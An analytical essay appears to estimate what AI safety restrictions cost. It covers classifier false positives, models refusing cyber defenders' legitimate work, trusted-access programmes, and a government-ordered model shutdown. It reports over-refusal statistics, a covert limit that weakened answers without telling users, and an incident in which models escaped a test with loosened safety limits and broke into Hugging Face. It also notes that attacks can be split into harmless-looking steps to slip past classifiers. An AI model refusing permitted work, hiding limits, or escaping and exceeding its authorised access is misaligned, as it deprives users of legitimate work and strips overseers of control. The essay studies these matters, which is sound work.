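On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. Over several weeks it had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed content from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent across its products. The model itself should now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and biology coursework.

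The model still falls back for virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The number of harmless requests that the classifier still blocks depends on each product's starting rate as well as on the 85 per cent fall. If biology fallbacks made up 2 per cent of requests in a chat product and 0.1 per cent in a coding tool, the same fall would prevent 17,000 fallbacks per million requests in the chat product and 850 in the coding tool.

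It is also uncertain what the 85 per cent refers to. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that the new safeguards fire 85 per cent less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower group than all biology-related fallbacks. Suppose the old classifier blocked 800 everyday questions and 200 professional ones. If the new one blocked 85 per cent fewer everyday questions but just as many professional ones, 320 blocks would remain, an overall fall of 68 per cent.

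The most important missing figure is the change in how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but the post gives no number, so readers can't tell how much of the drop in wrong blocks came from letting more harmful requests through. In the earlier example, the strict setting caught 9.9 of the 10 harmful requests and produced 10,000 false positives, which an 85 per cent cut would reduce to 1,500. If the new classifier still catches 9.9, it has become better at separating harmful requests from legitimate ones. If it catches only 9, Anthropic has mostly moved along the old curve, avoiding about 9,400 wrong blocks for each additional harmful request that gets through. That could still be a good decision.

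Measuring the change would take some effort. Real harmful requests are too rare to learn much from, so testers have to write their own, including well-disguised ones. They would need roughly 2,000 test requests for each version of the classifier to reliably tell a miss rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent.

A developer can also reduce blocked requests by changing what it allows, without making its classifier more accurate. Anthropic reported that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software flaws, which it had not allowed with Fable 5.

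Accuracy probably improved as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the new classifiers got a perfect score on a test of harmful cybersecurity requests and blocked much less defensive coding work than Fable 5's classifiers did. However, a perfect score doesn't show how close a classifier is to missing a harmful request. The card also says that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and that the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. More capable models may therefore need stricter classifiers, so false positives could rise again even as the classifiers improve.

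Anthropic's definition of a false positive also leaves out some of the largest losses. The company counts a block as a false positive only when the request falls outside the categories it wants to block, which include virology. When a vaccine researcher asks about growing a virus and gets the weaker model, Anthropic records a correct block, even though the request was legitimate. The false-positive rate could fall to zero while professional biologists still couldn't use the model for their work.

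### A test by outsiders

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small independent test using 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them, or 36 per cent. Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
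| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how many phases can coexist in a mixture. Neither answer seems likely to help anyone make a weapon. The results fit Anthropic's description of its launch settings, so the rates for biology and medicine have presumably fallen since August.

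The 36 per cent block rate depends on the test's choice of subjects, half of which are in or near biology, so it does not estimate how often ordinary users are blocked. If 2 per cent of real requests were about such subjects and the classifier blocked 72 per cent of them, as it did in the test, the overall rate would be about 1.4 per cent.

Fifteen questions per subject is also very few. The test's write-up emphasizes that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the classifier treated the two subjects alike. For computer security, the true rate of blocking could be as high as about one in five. The computer security questions also tested only knowledge, whereas Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards mainly concern practical tasks such as writing attacks. Still, the test leaves little doubt that the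 classifier blocked a large share of harmless biology questions, as Anthropic had said it would.

In this test, a block produced an error message in Claude Code, not a fallback. According to the test's write-up, one such error can halt a longer job in which several AI agents work together. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, likewise reported that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Users can lose much more from a stopped session than from a slightly worse answer.

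### Turning blocked requests into a cost

The loss from a wrong block consists of the difference in quality between the model and its fallback, the time the user loses, the value lost when users leave for another product, and research that doesn't happen. To see how these add up, suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 10,000 requests.

| Loss | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worse answers | Each fallback answer is worth 40 cents less | $4,000 |
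| Lost time | 1,000 users lose 15 minutes, at $60 an hour | $15,000 |
| Users who leave | 20 people switch to a product worth $50 less to them | $1,000 |
| Research not done | 10 projects lose $5,000 each | $50,000 |
| Total | | $70,000 |

The average loss is $7 per blocked request. In the earlier example, the step from loose to strict blocked 10,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped. At $7 each, the step would be worthwhile only if stopping one more harmful request averted at least $70,000 of expected harm. Ten requests out of 10,000 account for most of the total loss, so a survey of a few hundred blocked users would probably miss them.

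The drop in answer quality is the easiest loss to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it answered itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 per cent of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. The combined rate was 22.0 per cent, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15 per cent of the tasks. The two models answered different tasks, so the five-point gap might reflect a difference in difficulty. But Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8 per cent of tasks when it took the whole test alone, so the diverted tasks were probably no harder than the rest.

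Users lose much more when no fallback model answers the blocked request. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures, and its rank fell from second to 94th. A developer that has decided to block a request can therefore easily reduce the harm to legitimate users by having a weaker model answer instead, as long as that model is safe.

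The gap also changes as models improve. The following scores are from Anthropic.

| Test | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 24.7% | 52.6% | 29.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 57.8% | 60.9% | 56.6% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 17.1% | 31.4% | 26.9% |

In August, a researcher whom Fable 5 sent to Opus 5 may have lost very little. Opus 5 scored higher on two of the tests, although its lead in science was within the margin of error. Fable 5's low score on AutomationBench may be partly due to the zero it received whenever its safeguards intervened. In September, Fable 5.1 came out and led Opus 5 in science by more than 23 points. Researchers therefore probably lost much more from each blocked request, within weeks of an update that had reduced the number of blocks.

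These scores understate the gap in biology, because Anthropic ran the Fable models with their safeguards on, and when the safeguards intervened on a biology task, Opus 5 usually did it instead. A better way to measure the gap would be to give the same biology tasks to Opus 5 and to Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and have experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

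There is less evidence about users who leave. In the Agents' Last Exam results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished ahead of Fable 5 with a combined rate of 24.0 per cent, so some users had little reason to put up with the blocks. When a user leaves, the developer loses all their future requests, not just the blocked ones, and so may lose far more than one fee. Society loses only the difference in value between the two products. But if the rival's safeguards are weaker, some harmful users will move too, and the restriction will prevent less harm than the developer would estimate from its own records.

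Users may lose more when they don't know a restriction applies. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on a safeguard that weakened the model's answers about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but researchers objected strongly, and within a day or so the company apologised and promised to make it visible. A user who sees a block can turn to another tool. When limits are hidden, users can't tell whether a disappointing answer was weakened, so even those whose requests were unaffected have to check more of their results.

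The hardest loss to value is the research that users don't do because a model blocked their requests. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind to 12 biological targets, a first step in developing many drugs, and nearly half of the designs worked in the laboratory. The usual rate is between 10 and 15 per cent. To get one working design, a laboratory has to make and test eight on average at a success rate of 12.5 per cent, but only two at 50 per cent. Multiplying the six tests saved by the cost of a test gives a rough value of access for this task.

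However, that calculation compares Mythos 5.1 with current practice, and a biologist whose request is blocked can still use Opus. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes earlier results from a combination of Mythos and Opus models, so the weaker models can evidently do some of this work. The loss may also take years to appear, because early design is a small part of developing a drug. Anthropic also points to policy and operational bottlenecks later in the process.

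Some of these losses are cross-effects rather than forgone use. For example, blocking a vaccine or diagnostics project may make it more expensive to prepare for an outbreak, including a deliberate one.

### Running the classifiers and vetting the users

Classifiers also need computing power. Anthropic screens Fable 5.1's traffic for harmful cybersecurity requests in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines only the traffic the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

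This two-stage arrangement can save a lot of money. Suppose that a million answers cost $50,000 to produce and that the second-stage classifier needs a fifth as much computing as an answer. Running it on everything would cost $10,000. If the probe cost 0.1 per cent as much as an answer and sent 2 per cent of the traffic to the second stage, the two stages together would cost $250. With these invented figures, the computing expense is small compared with the $70,000 cost of wrong blocks. But harmful requests that the probe misses never reach the second stage, so the developer has to set the probe to send on anything remotely suspicious.

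Safeguards also require staff. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams, whose work presumably suffered. Monitoring for misuse can require a developer to store customers' data, which some customers dislike. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps this data in the customer's own cloud storage instead.

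A more accurate classifier would not solve the problem for professional biologists, because the classifier is designed to block their work. They need trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. Anthropic's version, the Life Sciences Verification Program, offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while other safeguards remain in place. In September, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to admit more.

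Vetting lets a developer block fewer legitimate requests because it identifies users who are less likely to make harmful ones. If harmful requests are 100 times rarer among vetted biologists than among the public, catching each additional one means blocking 100 times as many harmless requests, so the developer should use a much looser threshold for the biologists. This benefit depends on the quality of the vetting, because an attacker could get the looser threshold through one dishonest employee or stolen password at an approved laboratory.

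Each application for trusted access takes staff time at the developer and the laboratory, however often the applicant expects to use the model. If that time costs $2,000 in total, vetting is worthwhile for a laboratory that would otherwise lose $5,000 on a project, but not for a student who loses $20 a year from ten wrongly blocked requests at $2 each. Trusted access therefore suits heavy professional users, and everyone else needs a more accurate classifier.

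Users also lose time waiting for access. Fable 5 came out in June, and the first biologists entered the programme around the beginning of September. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but those in biology and chemistry could still use only Opus-class models.

Some researchers may never qualify for special access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Such criteria favour large, well-funded laboratories over small companies and independent scientists, who may be just as trustworthy but find it harder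 to prove. Nationality can matter too. In September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so a vaccine laboratory in Nairobi or São Paulo had to use Opus instead.

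## What do cyber defenders lose when capabilities are withheld?

Security teams have to do much of what attackers do. They take malicious programs apart, search their own systems for flaws, and sometimes break in to confirm that a flaw is real. When a model refuses this work, protecting a system costs more, so most of the loss is a cross-effect rather than forgone use. Researchers have measured how often models refuse defenders and how many more flaws a stronger model finds, but these measurements don't give the cost in dollars.

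### Refusals in a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the competition, all from defenders doing what the rules allowed. AI models refused 291 of them, or 12.2 per cent.

| Model | Prompts refused |
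|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta, open-weight) | 6.6% |

Refusals were most common for requests to harden systems by closing off weak settings (43.8 per cent) and to analyse malware (34.3 per cent). The rate was 22.7 per cent for vulnerability assessment, 18.9 for incident response and zero for log analysis. Campbell and colleagues don't give the number of prompts in each category, and some may be very small. The hardening figure could come from seven refusals in 16 prompts, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent.

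Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent for other prompts. But the overall refusal rate implies that only about 120 prompts contained such a word, so these prompts account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals fairly well from a numerical summary of a prompt's whole meaning, but hardly better than chance from attack words and claims of authorisation.

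The models refused 21.8 per cent of prompts in which students said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning the "blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6 per cent of other prompts. People trying to get around safeguards often make the same claim, so the models may have learned to refuse prompts that include it. Another possible explanation is that students mentioned their role mainly when a request looked risky. To separate the two explanations, Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused prompts without the claim, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. This is only weak support for the first explanation, because a model's answers vary between attempts and some of the refused prompts would probably have succeeded on a second try without rewriting. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50 per cent for prompts with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, seems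 to be based on about ten prompts.

Software identified the refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help". When three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand, they counted 35 per cent as refusals, while the software counted 50 per cent. This doesn't show that the published rates are upper bounds, as Campbell and colleagues conclude, because the software flagged only 12.2 per cent of all responses, so the 200 must have contained far more refusals than usual. The agreement figures imply that about 65 of the 100 flagged responses were real refusals and that the software missed about five among the other 100. If these error rates hold for the whole dataset, the missed refusals nearly offset the false ones and the total is still about 290, so the overall rate may be roughly right. But about a third of the flagged responses were probably not refusals, which makes comparisons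 between kinds of prompt less reliable.

Campbell and colleagues write in their methods section that they correlated each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. This is the closest the study comes to measuring an outcome. Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret, because weaker teams might ask for different kinds of help.

The study also doesn't estimate how much harm a refusal does. Suppose a security analyst sends 40 requests a day and the model refuses five. The analyst loses five minutes a day if rewording each request takes a minute, but five hours if they have to do each task by hand and that takes an hour. The dataset contains single prompts and answers, not what followed, so it can't show which case is more typical. Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to do more damage when AI agents work alone, since an agent may fail without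 reporting it.

### What newer models refuse

All three models in the study date from 2024. The complaint was still common in 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that the leading models refused defenders' requests at high rates. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed routine incident-response work to the weaker Opus 4.8.

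The 60 per cent fall in cybersecurity interventions that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 is an average over all Claude Code users, most of whom are presumably not security staff. Anthropic also describes it as a 60 per cent fall in false positives, but interventions include blocks that the company intended. According to Anthropic, the safeguards still redirect penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits, and scanning compiled programs for flaws, so a professional penetration tester may have noticed little change. The 12.2 per cent from the student competition can't simply be reduced by 60 per cent, because the models, the users and the definition of a refusal differ.

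OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports completion rates by level of access on an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
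| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the separate classifier that screens requests, yet the completion rate barely changed. For this kind of work, the model's own training stops the defender, so a developer that only loosened its classifier would achieve almost nothing. However, the test is weak evidence about everyday defensive work, because OpenAI chose especially dangerous requests. One asked for a tool to decrypt a browser's stored cookies without triggering the Mac's password prompts. OpenAI presumably wanted a public model to refuse some of these requests.

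A July 2026 incident gives some idea of how refusals can hinder defenders. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff wanted a model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

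Because of the refusals, Hugging Face lost time on the failed attempts and on switching models, and the work may have suffered if the second model was worse. The company doesn't say how long the switch took, but it counts as a benefit that no stolen passwords or attack data left its own systems. Few organisations could have changed models so easily during an emergency. A hospital with two IT staff might have had to spend several days reading logs by hand.

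### What a stronger model finds

Defenders also lose when a developer withholds a model altogether, because they have to use an older one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported 22 security-sensitive bugs found with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and later 271 found with Mythos Preview. These counts alone don't show that the newer model was 12 times as good.

The comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, because Mozilla did not run a controlled test. The second search may have used more computing, covered more of the code or used better software for directing the model, and the people running it had experience from the first. Any of these could have raised the count even with the old model. The first search had also already removed some of the easier bugs, which could have lowered the second count. To separate these effects, Mozilla would have to run both models on the same version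 of Firefox with the same budget and instructions, and count the serious flaws that only the newer one found.

OpenAI has made a cleaner comparison on Linux. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 flaws, nearly six times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, which developed 166 with the same research software. Part of the gap could reflect refusals rather than lack of skill, because Sol is the general model that completed almost none of the advanced requests in OpenAI's August test. The count also measures the ability to exploit flaws, which helps defenders decide which flaws to fix first but does not fix them.

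GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had not known about and classed as high severity, so Mythos Preview had evidently left many serious bugs unfound. Each time defenders get a new model late, they will therefore probably miss flaws that others could find. The loss in security depends on how many of those flaws attackers would have found in the meantime, which none of these counts measures. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access is better evidence, but it also measures disclosures rather than prevented break-ins.

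### Who gets trusted access

Trusted access can reduce these losses. Besides Project Glasswing, Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program, which reduces the safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Any security team doing legitimate work can apply. In August, Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that access to Mythos-class models would follow. Foreign defenders, like foreign biologists, could not get Mythos 5.1 when it came out in September.

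OpenAI started with a broader scheme, which it launched in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April, the company was adding tiers that offered more powerful capabilities to users who passed stricter identity checks, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the tiers differ, using a flaw that was already public. The standard model refused to write a demonstration attack. A vetted defender could get one to test on a private copy of the software, but only the top tier would run it against a live server.

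Daybreak now has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders and reserves Red, which has specialised models, for advanced research and testing. Members agree to identity checks, monitoring and legal undertakings, and since September individuals have also needed a hardware security key. OpenAI rated the hacking ability of its newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, "Critical" on the company's own scale, up from "High" for the previous model, and in November offered it only to selected Red customers.

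Large firms find it easiest to join access programmes. OpenAI's partial list of 17 early participants in its programme included eight banks or investment firms and nine companies that sold technology or security, but no hospital, school or water company. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) worries about independent open-source maintainers, who have no budget for security even though the big firms rely on their code. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders in general, but credits don't pay for volunteers' time.

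Being denied access to a capability matters less for shared software than for an organisation's own systems. When Mozilla fixes a bug, everyone who updates Firefox benefits, including people who could never have passed the vetting for access. But if a school has a forgotten administrator account on its network, nobody else will find it for the school.

Anthropic is also trying to provide a model's results without access to the model itself. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and partner companies are building the model into their products in a similar way. Customers can't ask the model to write an attack. This approach could considerably reduce what defenders lose from restriction in routine work such as patching. It would not have helped Hugging Face's staff much unless somebody had already built a product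 for reading attack logs.

### What is a head start worth?

Anthropic said Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. The value of that head start depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Suppose defenders need a certain number of months to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed, and attackers can't exploit it until they have an equivalent model. The flaw is then exposed for that many months minus the head start. The following figures are invented.

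| Software with the flaw | Months to fix and install | Months exposed: no head start | 1-month head start | 3-month head start | 6-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company servers | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital equipment | 24 | 24 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| Total | | 29 | 26 | 22 | 18 |

The first month of head start removes three months of exposure, one for each product. The second, third and fourth months remove two each, and every later month removes one, from the hospital equipment. Each extra month of delay is therefore worth less as the quick fixes are completed, although its value could stay high if a month of exposed hospital equipment is much more dangerous than a month of exposed browsers.

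In this example, a programme that halved the time needed to update hospital equipment would remove 12 months of exposure, more than the six-month head start would. The two also work well together, because defenders gain little from a head start they can't use.

Several complications reduce the value of giving defenders a head start. Attackers can learn where a flaw was from its published fix, so patches issued during the head start can put people who update slowly at greater risk. Attackers can also find many flaws without the newest model. And one developer can't guarantee how long the head start lasts. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. A month later, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cited a source who said GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with it, although Mythos did narrowly better on one major test. OpenAI restricted its model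 too, so the head start continued, but it then depended on both companies' security and judgement.

### Scoring requests by their content

Besides checking who is asking, as trusted access does, a developer can look more carefully at the request itself. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating each request on five properties.

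| Property | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | Likely harm if the user is an attacker | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | Expertise the answer demonstrates | Non-expert to expert |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential |
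| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Extremely rare to extremely common |

Scanning a private codebase for common security flaws contributes minimally to an attack. Writing an exploit for each flaw contributes meaningfully, and finding vulnerable targets online and running the exploits against them is nearly a complete attack.

The ratings, by design, don't depend on the user's stated purpose. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused a request and then complied when the same instructions followed a different introduction. If a developer applied the framework consistently, a student who mentioned the blue team would get the same answer as one who didn't.

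In another example, a user asks for a script that runs automatically whenever a machine starts up or someone logs in. A standard catalogue of attack techniques puts this request in the same category whether the machine is a Windows computer or a Cisco network device. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows version as low risk, simple and quite common among legitimate users. They rate the Cisco version as medium risk, expert-level and quite uncommon among them. A developer could use these ratings to allow the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one.

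The developer still has to choose the policy. The strictest policy that Linder and colleagues illustrate allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would block both scripts because their defensive benefit is negligible, even though administrators often need the Windows script.

The framework ranks requests but doesn't assign them dollar values. With those values, it could be used to estimate the cost of restriction. If defenders made a certain request 10,000 times a month and each answer saved them $50, blocking it would cost them $500,000 a month, and the block would be justified only if it prevented at least that much harm. Linder and colleagues suggest taking request frequencies from real data, since experts tend to generalise from the places where they have worked.

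Attackers can exploit the framework's focus on single requests by splitting an attack into many harmless-looking steps. Developers would also need software to assign the ratings, which Linder and colleagues leave to future work. Experts don't always agree on the right rating. The framework ignores stated intent, which makes sense when anyone can lie about it but discards useful information when the developer has checked the user's identity. The paper therefore suggests combining the ratings with tiers of verified access.

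### Wide or gated access?

Some security professionals think vetting is the wrong approach. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that developers should make advanced security capabilities widely available in their hosted models, and rely on monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. Saxe says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on a monitored service when they can strip the safety training from open-weight models that are only a few months behind.

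In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) complains that security analysts lose time when a model refuses legitimate work, while attackers can avoid this by choosing unrestricted models. Bianco advises teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback that won't. The advice is sensible, but Bianco works for Talos, the threat-research arm of Cisco, which sells security products and has joined OpenAI's access programme. Bianco also writes that the refusals delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face mentions no delay.

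The case for gating is that the best models offer attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber because of concerns that attackers could use it to do far more damage. Both companies sell these models, so they have a reason to describe them as powerful, but they also give up revenue by restricting them.

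Much of the disagreement depends on how good the unrestricted alternatives are. If an open-weight model is nearly as capable as the best hosted one, neither defenders nor attackers lose much by switching to it after a refusal. So if Bianco is right that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, the case for gating is weaker, but the safety penalty is also smaller. Switching is probably still harder for defenders, because a bank may need months to approve a Chinese model that a criminal can download in an afternoon. If Mythos 5 is as far ahead as Anthropic says, gating deprives both defenders and attackers of more.

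Outsiders can't easily check whether Saxe is right to be confident in monitoring. Attackers may avoid hosted models because of the monitoring, as Saxe thinks, or because the models refuse to help them. If the refusals are the reason, removing them would bring some attackers back. Monitoring also has to be fast. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out many thousands of actions in a weekend, so reviewers who closed suspicious accounts on Monday morning would have been too late.

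Saxe also points out that, as of 1 July 2026, attackers had used AI mostly to improve existing methods, with no sign of the crisis that supporters of restriction expected. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in about two weeks later. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) reports that, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI confirmed that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from a test with their safety limits loosened. The incident is only partial evidence against Saxe, because the intruders were not criminals and the break-in showed what such agents could do, but not how many attackers were using them.

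Ondrejka, whose company sells AI planning software to military commands, wants verified defenders to have the best tools. But Ondrejka concedes the sceptics' main point, that reconstructing an attack takes the same skill as building one, and that an intruder can steal a verified user's password.

Vetting users would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, since no outside user was involved. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises Daybreak customers to run them in isolated environments and have a separate system review risky actions. These precautions take staff time and slow the work down, even for defenders with full access.

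## What do sudden shutdowns reveal about the value of access?

When a sudden shutdown takes a model away from everyone on the same day, for reasons unrelated to their work, researchers can compare what people produced with and without it. This involves less guesswork than counting blocked requests, where an analyst still has to estimate what each request was worth.

Surveys are a weaker guide than shutdowns because people have to imagine how they would cope without a tool and may overlook the substitutes they would find. Comparing users with non-users can also mislead. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) points out that people choose whether and when to adopt a tool, so the two groups may differ in skill, motivation or the kind of project they work on. A sudden shutdown affects all users at once, however skilled or motivated they are.

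Output also changes for other reasons, such as holidays, so researchers use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among unaffected people from the change among affected ones. Suppose programmers who lose a model go from 20 finished tasks a week to 17, while programmers who never used it go from 18 to 17. The first group's output fell by three tasks and the second's by one, so the estimated effect of the shutdown is a loss of two tasks a week. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the shutdown. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the two groups' output moved together beforehand.

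### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

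The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters usually concern sales to specific parties, such as Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). It also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a short list of countries (15 C.F.R. § 744.22), although the order applied to foreigners from every country.

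It is doubtful that the department had this power. Under its rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology counts as an export only if someone "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who prompts a model never sees its parameters or source code, and notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But the same rules exempt compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort. One company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it.

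Users could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, or to competitors' models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed programmers through the shutdown and found that most moved to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. Hua also compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. For each group, Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged into the project within a week.

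| Period | Pull requests crediting Claude that named Fable 5 | All pull requests merged within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before launch | None | 92.7% |
| First three days | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| Suspension | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| Two weeks after return | 26.9% | 90.5% |

The Fable 5 users' merge rate fell when they lost the model, but it fell again after they got it back. After subtracting the change among the other programmers, Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The Fable 5 users each opened about five pull requests a day during the suspension, or 95 over 19 days. Losing the model would therefore have kept about one pull request per person from being merged within a week at the central estimate, and only about four at the top of the interval.

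This is good evidence against a large loss of finished work, but merges are a crude measure. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the programmers merged 95 per cent themselves, usually within half an hour, so a merge shows only that the programmer thought the work was done. More than nine in ten pull requests were already being merged, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate. A programmer who needed three attempts with Opus 4.8 instead of one with Fable 5 would also have had much the same record of merges. The number of pull requests didn't fall during the suspension, which suggests that people were not working much more slowly, but Hua had no reliable comparison group for that figure.

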